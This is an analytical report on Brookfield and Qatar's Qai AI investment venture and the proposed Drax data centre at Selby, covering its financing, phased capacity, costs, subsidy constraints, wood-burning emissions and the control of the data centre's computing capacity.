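A credit office could still be useful to the venture, because data centres are built mostly with borrowed money. It could also have been worth opening without any data centres, because Qatar's government and banks have borrowed billions of dollars through private debt sales since the war started, and a lender would want to be nearby. Other investment firms have made the same move, including BlackRock's Global Infrastructure Partners, which already has an office in Doha.

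Brookfield continued to invest in the Gulf despite the war. In July it raised about $2bn, including money from Saudi Arabia's PIF, for a private equity fund that will invest half its capital in the kingdom, according to Gulf Times' *Brookfield raises $2bn for Middle East fund from Saudi PIF, other investors* (2026). Two days earlier it had joined a $16bn deal for Kuwait's oil pipelines, which the state oil company will lease back. The pipelines already exist, and the deal gives Brookfield a long contract with a government-backed customer, which is what it says it wants from data centres.

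Brookfield's largest AI projects are all outside the Gulf. The French and Swedish plans are older than the venture with Qai. The biggest project is at Paducah, Kentucky, on land owned by the US Department of Energy. The department chose Brookfield to develop and operate a 1.8 GW data centre campus there, with completion expected in 2031, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026).

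Brookfield may not be responsible for all of the department's $100bn figure for Paducah. At Epoch AI's rate, 1.8 GW of data centres would cost about $79bn. Most of the difference could be the power supply, which the energy company NextEra is to build and own. NextEra plans 2 GW of gas-fired generation and up to 2.6 GW of batteries. Kentucky's regulator must approve the agreement to supply electricity.

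No Qatari investor has been named in any of these three projects. The department calls Paducah "privately funded" and names no Gulf investor. Qatari money could still be invested indirectly, because QIA has invested with Brookfield for years and Brookfield does not publish a full list of its funds' clients. KIA is a named investor in BAIIF, so Kuwait has a clearer link than Qatar to Brookfield's AI projects outside the Gulf.

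The table sorts the AI projects by who is behind them.

| Behind it | Project | Headline sum | Position at the end of October 2026 | Qatari state money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The venture | Integrated Compute Center, Qatar | Part of the $20bn | Announced; no site or capacity given | Expected through Qai |
| Qai | Chips in MEEZA's data centre, Qatar | Not given | Agreement made, installation under way | Yes, amount unknown |
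| Brookfield | Data centres in France | €30bn | Announced plan | None named |
| Brookfield | Data centre campus in Sweden | Within an earlier total of up to $30bn with France | Announced plan | None named |
| Brookfield | Paducah campus, Kentucky | Over $100bn, probably including power plants | Developer chosen; power agreement awaits approval | None named |

The project with MEEZA is the only one in the table where Qatari state money is clearly being spent, and it is probably the smallest.

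On 21 November 2026, after the Drax announcement, Al-Sowaidi and Bruce Flatt signed another agreement between QIA and Brookfield, a memorandum of understanding on investments in critical industries, according to The Peninsula's *QIA, Brookfield Corporation announce initiative to explore investments in critical industries* (2026). The parties are QIA itself, rather than Qai, and Brookfield Corporation, the asset manager's majority owner. They agreed only to explore possible investments, so the memorandum adds nothing to the venture's $20bn and commits no money to Drax.

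## The Drax agreement of November 2026

Two days after Brookfield and Qai announced their venture in December 2025, Drax published a plan for a data centre at its power station near Selby, North Yorkshire. The plan and the venture had no public connection until 3 November 2026, when Drax named the venture as the source of capital for a much larger project on the same land.

### A power company looks for a partner

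Drax first proposed a 100 MW data centre that could open by 2027, according to Data Centre Review's *Drax outlines 100MW data centre plan at Selby power station*. It had not applied for planning permission and was still working out the details. The title of its 11 December trading update, "Strong performance and options to invest", suggests the plan was only an option at that stage. When it published its annual results in February 2026, Drax was considering 1.2 GW in the long run, according to Bioenergy News' *Drax posts record renewable generation*. It still had to get consents and decide whether the investment made sense.

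Drax would have struggled to pay for even the first 100 MW. That much capacity costs £2.5bn on Brookfield's later estimate. Drax expected its existing businesses to produce about £3bn of free cash flow from 2025 to 2031, and by July 2026 it had committed just over £1bn to batteries and the purchase of a solar and wind company. It had also never run a data centre, so it needed a partner with capital and customers.

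The plan moved slowly during the first half of 2026. Cutler (2026) reported that in April Drax was still evaluating the 100 MW data centre, which it hoped to expand to more than 1 GW after 2031. In July, Drax (2026) told shareholders that it aimed to submit a planning application before the end of the year.

The government had meanwhile rejected a bid to make the site part of an AI Growth Zone. The York and North Yorkshire Combined Authority led the bid with the University of York. In early August, a senior member of the university wrote to student campaigners that Drax was "no longer under consideration". Harrison-Broninski (2026) revealed the letter two months later in *UK government rejects bid for biomass-powered AI growth zone*.

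Drax therefore lost the planning support that growth zones get, and any discount on electricity. It may instead get some help through the Data Centre Covenant, whose criteria it believes its project meets, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Drax Turns a 4 GW Grid Connection Into a £20 Billion AI* (2026). Brookfield signed three months after the university's letter, so it evidently did not consider growth zone status essential.

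### What the partners signed

Drax's project page describes the deal as "an agreement to develop a strategic partnership", and the partners still have to negotiate the commercial agreements that would bind them to build anything. The headline on Drax's press release, which Biomass Magazine reproduced in *Drax, Brookfield, Radiant and Qai announce £20 billion partnership*, makes the deal sound more settled than it is.

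The headline also names four companies, while Drax lists only Brookfield and Radiant as the other parties to the agreement, with Qai taking part through the venture. *Qai builds strong global AI partnerships through major UK data centre project* (2026), in Doha's The Peninsula, presented the Drax project as a major initiative under the venture and part of Qai's international strategy. MEED's *Qatar's Qai backs UK's Drax data centre project* (2026) reported that the venture would provide capital for a data centre of more than 1 GW, which would mean the whole site rather than just the first phase.

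Nexithon Technologies sets out how the partners plan to divide the work:

- Drax provides the land, handles planning and connects the data centre to its power supply.
- Radiant designs the data centre and finds customers for it.
- Brookfield and Qai provide capital and operating experience through the venture.

Drax says the partners will "jointly develop, deliver and operate" the data centre, although Radiant is the obvious company to run it day to day, since running data centres is its business.

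On its project page, Drax doesn't name an owner for the buildings or the chips. Nexithon Technologies describes Drax as renting out its grid connection, which would make it a landlord. A sale of the land, or a share in the project, would also fit what Drax has published. Like the other partners, Drax has to make a final investment decision, so it probably expects to contribute something besides land. Its earnings from the data centre will depend on terms the partners have yet to agree.

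### Three phases

| Phase | New capacity | Timing | Source of power | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Up to 100 MW | From the first quarter of 2028 | National grid | Up to 100 MW |
| 2 | 500 MW | 2028 to 2031 | Drax's generators | About 600 MW |
| 3 | Not fixed | After 2031 | Drax's generators | More than 1 GW |

Drax has described the size of the second phase in two ways. Its project page gives an ambition "to ramp up to 500MW of capacity", which sounds like a total that includes the first phase. But an automated summary of Drax's stock market statement of 3 November, *Strategic partnership for GW-scale data centre*, gives "an additional 500MW", and Stan also reports that the phase would add 500MW.

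The larger figure is probably right, because companies usually word a stock market statement more carefully than a web page. The power supply also supports it. Drax's subsidy contract lets it ask to send up to 500 MW from its own generators to a data centre, and the first phase would run on grid power, leaving all 500 MW for the second. At Brookfield's average cost for the site, the extra 100 MW would cost about £2bn.

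The first phase has slipped from 2027 to early 2028. The second phase is more ambitious than Drax's earlier plans, which as recently as April mentioned nothing between the initial 100 MW and an expansion after 2031.

The later phases matter most to Drax. Its chief executive, Will Gardiner, told Bloomberg that these phases would secure the power station's future "for another 50 years", according to Stan. The first phase would not, because it would use electricity bought from the grid. It would mainly show that Drax can attract a customer.

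### Conditions for the first phase

| Condition | Position in November 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Planning permission | Drax was preparing an application and expected to start consulting local people that month |
| Approvals from regulators and network companies | Still needed |
| An acceptable tenant | None named |
| Commercial agreements between the partners | Still to negotiate |
| A final investment decision by each partner | None made |

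The partners have not announced meeting any of these conditions since the signing. The consultation is the first step that local people would notice. Drax and Brookfield also expect to set up a voluntary community benefits fund, on top of anything the planning authority requires, but have not said how large it would be.

Drax presumably needs the network approvals, despite the site's 4 GW of grid access, because its connection is mainly for exporting electricity and a data centre would import it.

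The timetable is very tight, because the first quarter of 2028 ends less than 17 months after the signing. In July Drax planned to apply for planning permission by the end of 2026, but in November it was aiming to begin the planning process "in the coming months", which could mean 2027 (Sean, 2026, *Brookfield plans £20bn AI data centre at Drax power station*). If Drax applied in January and got permission by the summer, it would have about nine months to build and equip the data centre. Radiant would also have to sign a customer by the summer, because the partners don't plan to start construction without one. A delay to late 2028 or 2029 seems more likely than an opening on time.

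### The cost per megawatt

Brookfield estimates £2.5bn for up to 100 MW, or £25m per megawatt, and £20bn for the whole site, or £20m per megawatt if the site reaches exactly 1 GW. Both per-megawatt figures are rough, since Brookfield said the total could exceed £20bn and Drax is aiming for more than 1 GW. The comparisons here use a rate of $1.34 to the pound, based on Stan's conversion of £20bn to $26.8bn.

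The closest British comparison is a 1.4 GW site in Greater Manchester. Its developers expected £10.7bn of private investment during construction, according to Electrical Review's *Manchester’s Future Point clinches 1.4 GW connection to woo hyperscalers*.

| Project or estimate | Total | Per megawatt | Chips included? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drax, first phase | £2.5bn for up to 100 MW | £25m | Very probably |
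| Drax, whole site | Over £20bn for over 1 GW | About £20m | Yes |
| Epoch AI, typical cost | $44bn per GW of server power | £33m | Yes |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | $38bn per GW | £28m | Yes |
| Epoch AI, without computing hardware | $14bn per GW | £10m | No |
| Ofgem, implied average | Not given | £9.5m | Evidently not |
| Future Point, Manchester | £10.7bn for 1.4 GW | £7.6m | Almost certainly not |

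The Manchester site would be larger than Drax, but its announced investment is about half as much, mostly because only the Drax figure includes chips. Announced investment is therefore a poor way to rank British data centres unless the figures cover the same costs.

Brookfield's figures are low for a data centre that includes chips. Part of the gap may come from how the companies measure capacity. Epoch AI's figure of $44bn is for each gigawatt of power used by the servers alone, while developers often count all the electricity a site can draw, including for cooling. If Drax used 1.3 units of electricity for each unit that reached the servers, the most that the Covenant allows for new sites, a 100 MW data centre would have 77 MW for its servers. At Epoch AI's rate, the data centre would cost $3.4bn, or £2.5bn, which matches Brookfield's estimate for the first phase.

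The same adjustment does not fully explain the £20bn. A 1 GW site would have about 770 MW for servers and cost about £25bn. Brookfield's total leaves £17.5bn for the 900 MW that would follow the first phase, or £19.4m per megawatt, which is 22% less than in the first phase.

Some saving is plausible, because the first phase may include roads and electrical work that the whole site will use, and Drax already has generators and cooling systems. But by Bernstein's figures, generators, transformers and cooling make up only about 15% of a typical data centre's cost, and each new building would still need some equipment. No one can know what chips will cost after 2031, either. The £20bn figure is a useful indication of scale, but a lender would not treat it as a budget.

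The government also used a £20bn figure in 2025, when it announced that the AI Growth Zone in the North East could attract up to that amount. *Zoned by the Applicants* (EuropeanPowell, 2026) describes an official explanation that the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption later obtained. The figure was an estimate of the investment needed to use the site's electricity supply, and nobody had committed the money. Brookfield may have calculated its own £20bn in much the same way, by multiplying the available power by a cost per megawatt.

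### How much of it the venture could pay for

At $1.34 to the pound, the first phase would cost about $3.4bn, a sixth of the venture's $20bn. The whole site would cost at least $26.8bn, a third more than the venture's total.

The money could run short well before the third phase. If the second phase costs between £19.4m and £25m per megawatt, its 500 MW would cost $13bn to $17bn, bringing the total for the first two phases to between $16bn and $20bn. That would leave the venture with little or nothing for the Integrated Compute Center in Qatar. Qai seems very unlikely to accept that, as Qatar's government is looking for investment at home after the war.

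These comparisons assume that the venture's $20bn includes borrowing, which it almost certainly does. If the $20bn were all equity and the venture borrowed 70% of the cost of each project, it could build about $67bn of data centres, which would easily cover Drax.

The partners could also pay for the later phases by enlarging the venture or bringing in more investors, which would be easier once the first phase had a paying tenant. Or they could sell part of the finished first phase and reuse the money. They would save the most if a tenant bought its own chips, because the venture would then finance only about a third of the cost. But many of Radiant's target customers want to rent computing capacity so that they don't have to buy chips.

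For now, the agreement gives the venture a possible use for about $3.4bn. The remaining roughly $23bn depends on demand in the 2030s and on investors who may not have joined yet.

### Qai's own share

Outsiders cannot tell how much Qatar would pay, because Brookfield and Qai have never published how they divide the venture. The amount also depends on how much the project borrows and on who buys the chips. The table shows what Qai would put into the first phase if the venture provided all the equity and the two partners split it equally.

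| Who buys the chips | Borrowing | Equity needed | Qai's half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The venture | None | £2.5bn | £1.25bn |
| The venture | 70% | £750m | £375m |
| The tenant | None | £800m | £400m |
| The tenant | 70% | £240m | £120m |

The highest figure is ten times the lowest. The second row is probably the best guide, although lenders might want more equity in a project that owns chips. Drax or Radiant could also provide some of the money, which would reduce Qai's contribution.

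At £375m, Drax would be a medium-sized investment for Qatar, smaller than the £500m QIA put into Severn Trent and about 3% of what the fund invested worldwide in 2025. On the same assumptions, Qai's half of the equity for the whole £20bn site would be £3bn (about $4bn), a quarter of QIA's 2025 total.

No partner has committed to building, so Qai has not had to pay for any construction at Drax. Anything it has spent so far would be its share of the cost of design, surveys, legal work and the planning application.

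### How investors reacted

Drax's shares rose almost 9% on the day of the announcement, taking its market value to nearly £3bn, according to Sean. The rise therefore added about £250m. Nexithon Technologies reports that no other company in the FTSE 250, an index of medium-sized British companies, did better that day, and that the index fell.

The gain looks modest compared with the share price in April. The shares rose nearly 8% during the day to reach 868.50p, according to BFM Bourse's *Drax s'envole à Londres*. They had traded at 882.80p on 30 April, when Drax had no partner, according to Cutler. Even a 9% rise would have left them slightly below that price.

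Nexithon Technologies reports that JPMorgan analysts thought the news could make investors more confident that the power station would keep running after its subsidy contract ends in March 2031. If they are right, some of the £250m gain came from the power station's prospects rather than the data centre's. The gain equals four to five months of the £600m to £700m that Drax aims to earn each year after 2027, before interest, tax and depreciation.

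The share price response was small for a project that Brookfield values at more than £20bn. Investors may have doubted that anyone would build it, or expected most of the profit to go to Brookfield and Qai. Both views seem reasonable, and the share price cannot show which mattered more.

### Will grid access bring a tenant?

The partners argue that data centre customers need electricity soon and that few other British sites can supply it. The long waits for a grid connection elsewhere support this. BCLP adds that the grid queue has had no way to prioritise strategically important projects. Sean cites CNBC on reports in October that Microsoft had dropped out as the main customer of a data centre near London because of grid connection delays. A customer like that might well be interested in Drax.

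Large customers have also signed long contracts for power generated next to a data centre. Kilby, a planned 2.67 GW power plant in West Texas, has a 20-year contract to supply a data centre that Microsoft will operate, according to National Grid. The plant's developers expect to deliver the first power by 2028. A similar contract at Drax would make the second phase much easier to finance.

But the first phase would take its electricity from the grid, at more than three times the French price, so it would not offer what Microsoft is getting in Texas. Drax's generators would become available only in the second phase. A customer that must keep its data in Britain might accept that, but one that only wants computing capacity could go to France, where Brookfield is also planning data centres.

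Customers that want to be in Britain have other sites to consider. The developers in Manchester expected a grid connection in 2028, the year Drax hopes to open, and planned more than 500 MW of low-carbon power on the site. At Cottam, a former coal power station in Nottinghamshire, developers plan an £11bn campus that would run on small nuclear reactors, according to East Midlands Combined County Authority's *Former Cottam power station to become UK’s first nuclear-powered data centre*. Cottam is less of a threat in 2028 because nobody has yet built such reactors in Britain, but it could compete with Drax's later phases.

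Drax's advantage may also shrink, because other sites will get connections sooner if the planned reforms of the grid queue work. Drax therefore has a strong reason to sign a tenant before the reforms take effect.

The size of the contract is a further difficulty. If the venture bought the chips, they would account for about £1.7bn of the first phase's £2.5bn. Recovering the cost of the chips over five years would take £340m a year. At the ratio of rent to cost in the earlier worked example, the building and its equipment would add about £90m a year. Customers would have to pay about £430m a year before electricity or any profit on the chips, and more than £600m with electricity.

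Few organisations in Britain could sign a contract of that size for five years. A large cloud company or AI developer could, but it might prefer its own chips and a site with more than 100 MW available from the start. Most of Radiant's target customers need less capacity. Sean reports that the first phase is meant for commercial customers, which would make it harder to rely on the government. Radiant could combine several smaller contracts, but each would take time to negotiate, and lenders would have to assess every customer.

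Radiant could in principle become the tenant and rent out the capacity. That would satisfy a lender only if Radiant already had customers under contract, because one year's payments would equal nearly half the company's value in February.

Grid access gives Drax a good chance of attracting interest but doesn't solve the problems of price and contract size. A named customer would be the first strong evidence that the project will go ahead. Nexithon Technologies and Sean take much the same view.

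If no tenant signs, Brookfield and Qai can invest somewhere else, but Drax has more to lose. According to Harrison-Broninski, the company is relying on a large data centre to keep its wood-burning power station profitable after its current subsidies run out in 2031.

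## Power, subsidy and emissions at Drax

At Drax, the investors would get access to electricity from the station's 4 GW connection to the national grid and from its four generating units, which burn wood pellets and can produce 2.6 GW.

Majid, in *Drax to open first data centre and scale back pellet production*, reported that the first phase would buy its electricity from the grid, through equipment that Drax originally used for coal generation. It would therefore burn no extra wood at Drax, although Byline Times' *Keir Starmer’s Government Allows UK’s Biggest Polluter to Power AI* (2026) describes the first 100 MW as bypassing the grid. The second phase would run on wood, taking power under a long contract directly from Drax's generators, which Gardiner, Drax's chief executive, describes as "existing and underutilised". They will have much more spare capacity from April 2027, when the government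 halves the subsidy that keeps them running.

### A subsidy for running less

The new subsidy is a Contract for Difference (CfD), which tops up a generator's revenue to an agreed "strike price". It runs from April 2027 to March 2031. According to Drax's *Low-carbon dispatchable CfD contract agreement* (2025), Drax signed it with the government-owned Low Carbon Contracts Company (LCCC) at a strike price of £109.90 per megawatt-hour in 2012 prices. That is about £151 in 2023–24 prices.

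LCCC pays Drax the difference between the strike price and a reference price. It sets the reference price before each season, using the prices at which traders are already selling that season's electricity. The strike price is £151, so if the reference price for a winter is £80, Drax gets a £71 top-up on each subsidised megawatt-hour, whatever it sells the electricity for. It would receive £211 in total on a windless evening when the market price is £140, but only £101 on a windy night when the price is £30, well short of the £151 it needs to cover its costs and earn a return. The contract therefore gives Drax an incentive to run when electricity is scarce.

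It also limits how much output can earn the top-up. The percentages below are shares of what the station would produce at full power. They come from a summary of the draft terms that Pocklington (2025), the energy department's most senior official, sent to Parliament, and from a statement by the department.

| | Summer | Winter | Whole year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum output | 11% | 33% | 22% |
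| Maximum output that earns the subsidy | 16% | 38% | 27% |

The yearly maximum is about 6 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 43% to 52% of the station's recent output, according to Argus Media. Drax pays a penalty if it produces too little. It can produce any amount above the maximum, but can sell that extra power only at the market price.

The government expected to pay about £470m a year, according to the Subsidy Advice Unit (2025), the part of the competition regulator that reviews large subsidies. Drax must return 30% of any profit the station makes between £160m and £210m a year, and 60% of any profit above that.

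The energy minister Michael Shanks said in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Statement by the Secretary of State for Energy Security and Net Zero* (2025) that Drax was running about two-thirds of the time, even when wind and solar power were plentiful. Under the new contract, he said, it would provide power "only when it is really needed". A data centre needs power day and night, so supplying one would work against that aim.

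### Permission for 500 MW

The government and LCCC would have to agree before Drax could use the contract's option to send up to 500 MW to a data centre. They would weigh value for consumers, energy security and sustainability, according to Stan. Pocklington's summary of the draft terms does not mention a data centre, so the option may have been added later.

Energy security is probably the hardest test. The government is paying for a station that can deliver full power on a cold, still evening, and the data centre would use 500 MW, about a fifth of the station's capacity. With Drax available, the energy department expected to buy 2.2 GW less backup capacity from other power stations. If the data centre kept its 500 MW on such evenings, the department might have to buy about 0.4 GW of that after all. Drax could avoid this by arranging for the data centre to cut its use or switch to its own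 backup generators when the grid is short of power.

Consumers could benefit from the profit share. If a data centre raised the station's yearly profit from £150m to £250m, and the contract counted that income, Drax would return £39m. They would still lose overall if replacing the lost backup cost more than that.

Under the contract, all of Drax's wood must come from sustainable sources, up from 70%, and wood from primary and old-growth forests cannot earn a subsidy. Byline Times overstates the problem in arguing that the data centre plan avoids these standards entirely, because Drax says the sourcing rule covers all the biomass it uses, and LCCC can end the contract after repeated serious breaches. But power for a data centre would presumably earn no subsidy, so the contract's main penalty, withholding subsidy, would not apply. The government could close this gap by making the same standards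 a condition of its consent.

The clause would matter for at most three years, because the second phase is not due before 2028. If that phase opened in 2030, Drax would need this consent for about a year. The larger political decision is whether a wood-burning station should keep running after that.

### After the subsidy

The station would lose money under normal market conditions without a subsidy, according to figures the energy department gave the Subsidy Advice Unit. Drax's *Low-carbon dispatchable CfD agreement* (2025) set a target for the station of £100m to £200m a year in earnings before interest, tax and depreciation under the contract. Without £470m of subsidy, the same running hours would produce a loss of £270m to £370m a year.

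Drax aims to earn over £500m a year from businesses other than its power station, so it could survive the station's closure. But one of those businesses makes wood pellets, and the station is a major customer.

A data centre using 500 MW all year would need about 4.4 TWh, which would cost about £660m from Drax at £151 per megawatt-hour. It would cost about £950m from the grid at the average price for very large British users, and about £270m at the French price. Drax might be able to charge less than £151, because a unit that runs all year spreads its fixed costs over more electricity. The data centre would also avoid many of the network charges and levies in the grid price. Power for the second phase could therefore well be cheaper than for the first, but it would still cost about twice as much as in France.

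Drax has few other ways to keep the station open after 2031, which gives Brookfield and Qai a strong position in price negotiations. It also makes Drax a riskier supplier, because if the station closed, the data centre would need another 500 MW from the grid, and network companies might not have approved that much.

Fuel cost is a further risk. Drax planned to buy about 80% of its wood from the United States, so the cost depends on the dollar exchange rate as well as the pellet market. Lenders will want to know who bears this risk in a long contract.

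Policy could also change. Shanks told Parliament that burning biomass without capturing the carbon "is not a long-term solution". If a later government charged, say, £50 a tonne for the carbon dioxide from Drax's chimney, the electricity would cost about £49 more per megawatt-hour, or an extra £215m a year for 500 MW.

None of these risks applies directly to the £2.5bn first phase, which would use grid power, so the venture could build it without ever buying electricity from Drax's generators. The climate dispute therefore mostly concerns the later phases, which would receive most of the £20bn.

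### Carbon at the chimney

Drax's power station emitted 14 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, more than any other site in the UK, according to the campaign group Biofuelwatch. *Burning trees to power AI, really?* (Ernsting and Palgrave, 2025) puts its emissions at about 13 million tonnes a year and its share of the country's electricity at less than 5%. All other UK power stations together emitted 48 million tonnes in 2024. Drax emits roughly five times as much per unit of electricity as the average for the rest, which include wind and nuclear power.

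Drax also emits more carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour than a modern gas plant, its most likely replacement. Burning wood at Drax releases about one tonne, compared with about 0.4 tonnes for gas. These figures are not seriously disputed, but there is disagreement over whether the carbon dioxide from wood should count towards the plant's emissions.

### Where the carbon is counted

Under international rules, countries leave carbon dioxide from burning wood out of their energy totals. To avoid counting the same carbon twice, the country where the trees grew is supposed to count it as a loss from the forest. When Drax burns American wood, Britain therefore records zero carbon dioxide, and the carbon belongs in the American accounts.

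Harrison-Broninski calls this a loophole. The rule makes sense for adding up the world's emissions, but it doesn't show that burning wood is harmless. It lets Britain take credit for replacing gas while another country records the loss of forest. The energy department valued the contract's emissions savings at £300m to £400m a year compared with gas. It did not directly include emissions from pellet supply chains abroad, and it assumed sustainable wood was low-carbon. The Subsidy Advice Unit told the department to provide better evidence for that assumption.

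Britain does regulate emissions from producing and transporting the pellets. The new contract cuts the limit from 55.6 to 36.6 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per megajoule of electricity, or from 200 to 132 kilograms per megawatt-hour. Drax's emissions in 2024 were less than half the old limit, according to Drax (2025). If so, the station already meets the new limit, and the "tough new measures" that Shanks promised would not force it to cut these emissions. Burning the pellets releases about five times as much carbon as the old limit allowed for producing and transporting them.

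### How long the forest takes

A power station burns a tree in minutes, but a new tree takes decades to absorb the same amount of carbon. Biofuelwatch quotes a 2021 letter signed by 500 scientists, who called the difference a "carbon debt" and warned that burning wood would increase warming "for decades to centuries".

The size of the carbon debt depends on what would have happened to the wood if it had not been burned. Suppose a power station emits one tonne of carbon dioxide at the end of each year for ten years, and new trees reabsorb each tonne at a steady rate over 50 years. When the station emits the tenth tonne, the trees have reabsorbed only 0.9 tonnes, leaving 9.1 tonnes in the air. If the station had instead burned sawdust that would have rotted steadily over five years, seven of the ten tonnes would have reached the air by then through rotting, so burning it would have added only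 three.

Drax's defence is closer to the second case. It says its North American suppliers work in sustainably managed forests, and that its pellets contain sawdust, branches, off-cuts and low-grade roundwood. The company also says it collects emissions data at every step of the supply chain, runs its trains on fuel made from waste and is working on wind-assisted ships.

The trains and ships affect only the smaller part of the emissions. The source of the wood matters much more. Roundwood (logs) is the difficult item on Drax's list because some of it might have come from trees that would otherwise have kept growing. "Sustainable" forestry usually means that the forest as a whole is not shrinking. That is worth requiring, but it doesn't show that burning the wood is better for the climate than burning gas over the next 30 years.

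Regulators and campaigners have also questioned whether Drax's wood is as sustainable as the company says. Majid reported that the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates what listed companies tell investors, was investigating Drax's wood sourcing. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, reported that the power station would stop using wood from Canada (*In Stopping Canadian Wood Pellet Imports, Drax Appears to Admit Unsustainable Practices*, 2026). NRDC treats the decision as close to an admission of unsustainable practices, but Drax could also have had commercial reasons, since it had closed a Canadian pellet plant and will need much less wood from 2027.

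In 2019 Drax proposed capturing the carbon dioxide at the chimney and storing it under the North Sea. Regrowing trees would then remove more carbon dioxide from the air than the station emitted. Byline Times reports that Drax has since effectively dropped further investment in carbon capture and turned to batteries and the data centre. Drax had asked for government support and a regional pipeline, and neither was in place.

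### The NRDC estimate

Campaigners often repeat an NRDC estimate that the data centre would need 4.9 million tonnes of wood a year and release an additional 8.6 million tonnes of carbon. The Stop Burning Trees Coalition's *Stop Drax's Dirty Data Centre* gives the estimate without a calculation, but other published figures show roughly how NRDC must have reached it.

The energy department expected Drax to need 3.3 million tonnes of pellets to generate 6 TWh. A 1 GW data centre running at full power all year uses 8.8 TWh, which would require 4.8 million tonnes of pellets at the same rate. The figure of 8.6 million tonnes of "carbon" from 4.9 million tonnes of wood must mean carbon dioxide, since wood cannot contain more than its own weight in carbon. Biofuelwatch's *OPEN LETTER* (2026) gives 13 million tonnes of emissions from 7.3 million tonnes of wood, or 1.78 tonnes of emissions per tonne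 of wood. At that rate, 4.9 million tonnes of wood would release 8.7 million tonnes.

| Electricity from Drax's generators | TWh a year | Wood, million tonnes | Carbon dioxide, million tonnes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subsidised output from 2027 | 6.0 | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| First phase, on grid power | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second phase, 500 MW all year | 4.4 | 2.4 | 4.3 |
| 1 GW all year, which NRDC appears to assume | 8.8 | 4.8 | 8.6 |
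| Biofuelwatch's figure for a recent year | About 13 | 7.3 | 13 |

The arithmetic is correct, but the estimate assumes a finished site in the 2030s that runs at full capacity and gets all its power from wood. The first 100 MW would come from the grid, and data centres seldom run at full capacity all year. At 80% of capacity, 900 MW from Drax's generators would require about 3.5 million tonnes of wood a year and release 6.2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

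The 8.6 million tonnes of emissions would be "additional" if the station would otherwise have closed in 2031, which is likely without a new subsidy or a large customer. They would not come on top of today's 13 or 14 million tonnes, because the station will burn much less wood from 2027. NRDC's wording is fair if the station would otherwise have closed, but the coalition doesn't explain that assumption, and a reader could easily add the 8.6 million tonnes to the current total.

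The table also supports the campaigners' political argument. If the second phase opened before 2031 and came on top of the subsidised output, the station would emit about 10 million tonnes a year, undoing more than half of the cut Shanks promised Parliament.

### The failed bid and the campaign

The rejected bid to make Drax part of an AI Growth Zone relied on carbon capture. The regional mayor, David Skaith, spoke of "a pathway to the world's first carbon-negative data centre" when he announced the bid in June 2025, Harrison-Broninski reports. Some of the University of York students who campaigned against the bid also worried that AI would take graduate jobs.

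The university told the students of the rejection in early August, but the news spread slowly. On 20 August Biofuelwatch published a letter in which 106 organisations urged ministers to reject the bid. They argued that approving it would overturn Shanks's assurance that Drax would run less.

The Stop Burning Trees Coalition says its supporters helped to stop the bid. They may have, but the bid also had other problems. Drax was retreating from the carbon capture that would have made the data centre carbon-negative, and one government department would have encouraged the station to run more while another paid it to run less. Some MPs were also hostile. The Conservative Sir Roger Gale accused Drax of "sleight of hand" for calling its power clean, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel called the idea of running AI data centres on it "ludicrous", according to Byline Times.

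Environmental groups had already written to data centre companies urging them not to work with Drax. After the November announcement, the coalition asked supporters to write to the leaders of Brookfield, Radiant and Qai. It accuses Brookfield of deforestation and human rights abuses in four countries, and contrasts the Drax deal with Brookfield's promise to "mitigate the impact of our operations on the environment".

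None of the three companies appears to have replied publicly. Brookfield is probably the most exposed to the campaign, because it invests for pension plans and endowments, some of which have climate policies and can choose another manager. Qai's only owner is the Qatari state, which depends on gas exports, so Qai is unlikely to withdraw over emissions in Yorkshire. The campaign might have more effect on possible tenants. A technology company with a public climate target would have to explain why its servers ran on electricity from burning wood, and the second phase cannot go ahead without customers.

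## State ownership, UK screening and control of the computing capacity

Drax says the data centre would strengthen "the UK's sovereign AI capability", although a company owned by the Qatari state would help to pay for it. Drax's argument is mostly about location. HM Treasury argues similarly that countries able to "host and power data centres will ensure their sovereignty".

A data centre's location determines which courts and police have authority over the building, but not who gets to use the computers or who could stop their use.

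### Four kinds of control

Four roles matter at a data centre, and one company can hold several of them. The partners have not published who will own what at Drax, so the second column is partly a guess.

| Role | Likely holder at Drax | What the holder could do | Main limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Owner of the building | The venture, on Drax's land | Sell it, refuse to renew a lease or, at worst, cut off power and cooling | The lease and the lenders |
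| Owner of the chips | The venture, Radiant or the tenant | Choose who rents them, and sell or remove them when the contract ends | Rental contracts, lenders and US export rules |
| Operator | Radiant | Suspend customers, decide whose work runs first and perhaps see data | Contracts, encryption, and computer misuse and data protection law |
| Tenant | Nobody yet | Decide which AI models run and who may use them | The lease and general law |

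The building's owner can enter it but can't read encrypted data on a customer's servers. If the owner cut the power during a lease, the tenant could ask an English court for damages and an order to restore the supply. A one-month shutdown would also cost the owner about £36m in lost income, while interest on the loans continued. That figure uses the earlier estimate that customers of the first phase would have to pay about £430m a year before electricity.

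Owning the chips gives more choice over customers, but mainly between contracts, because a five-year contract binds the owner as well as the customer. Recent Nvidia chips can keep data encrypted while they process it, making it harder for the owner or operator to see a customer's work.

The operator has the most day-to-day power. Radiant can build and run the data halls itself, as Sean notes, and its engineers would need administrator access to do so. Reading a customer's data without permission would be a crime under the Computer Misuse Act 1990. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would add regular oversight of data centres. They would have to report serious cyber incidents within 24 hours and in full within 72, according to BCLP's *If you build it will they come*.

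The tenant has the most influence over whether Britain benefits. If an American AI developer rented all 100 MW to serve customers around the world, Britain would host the computers without any guaranteed use of them, whoever owned the building. The UK government can secure capacity for itself more directly through its compute policy, which promises dedicated access for the Sovereign AI Unit and the AI Security Institute.

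Qai has more influence than a passive investor but less control than the phrase "Qatari-owned data centre" suggests. If Qai and Brookfield are equal partners, each can probably veto the budget, major asset sales and the largest contracts. Qai could then block a tenant before the lease was signed, but it could not switch off the servers or read customers' files without Radiant's help. The Peninsula describes the project as expanding Qai's presence in Britain, so Qai may well want some say in how the project develops.

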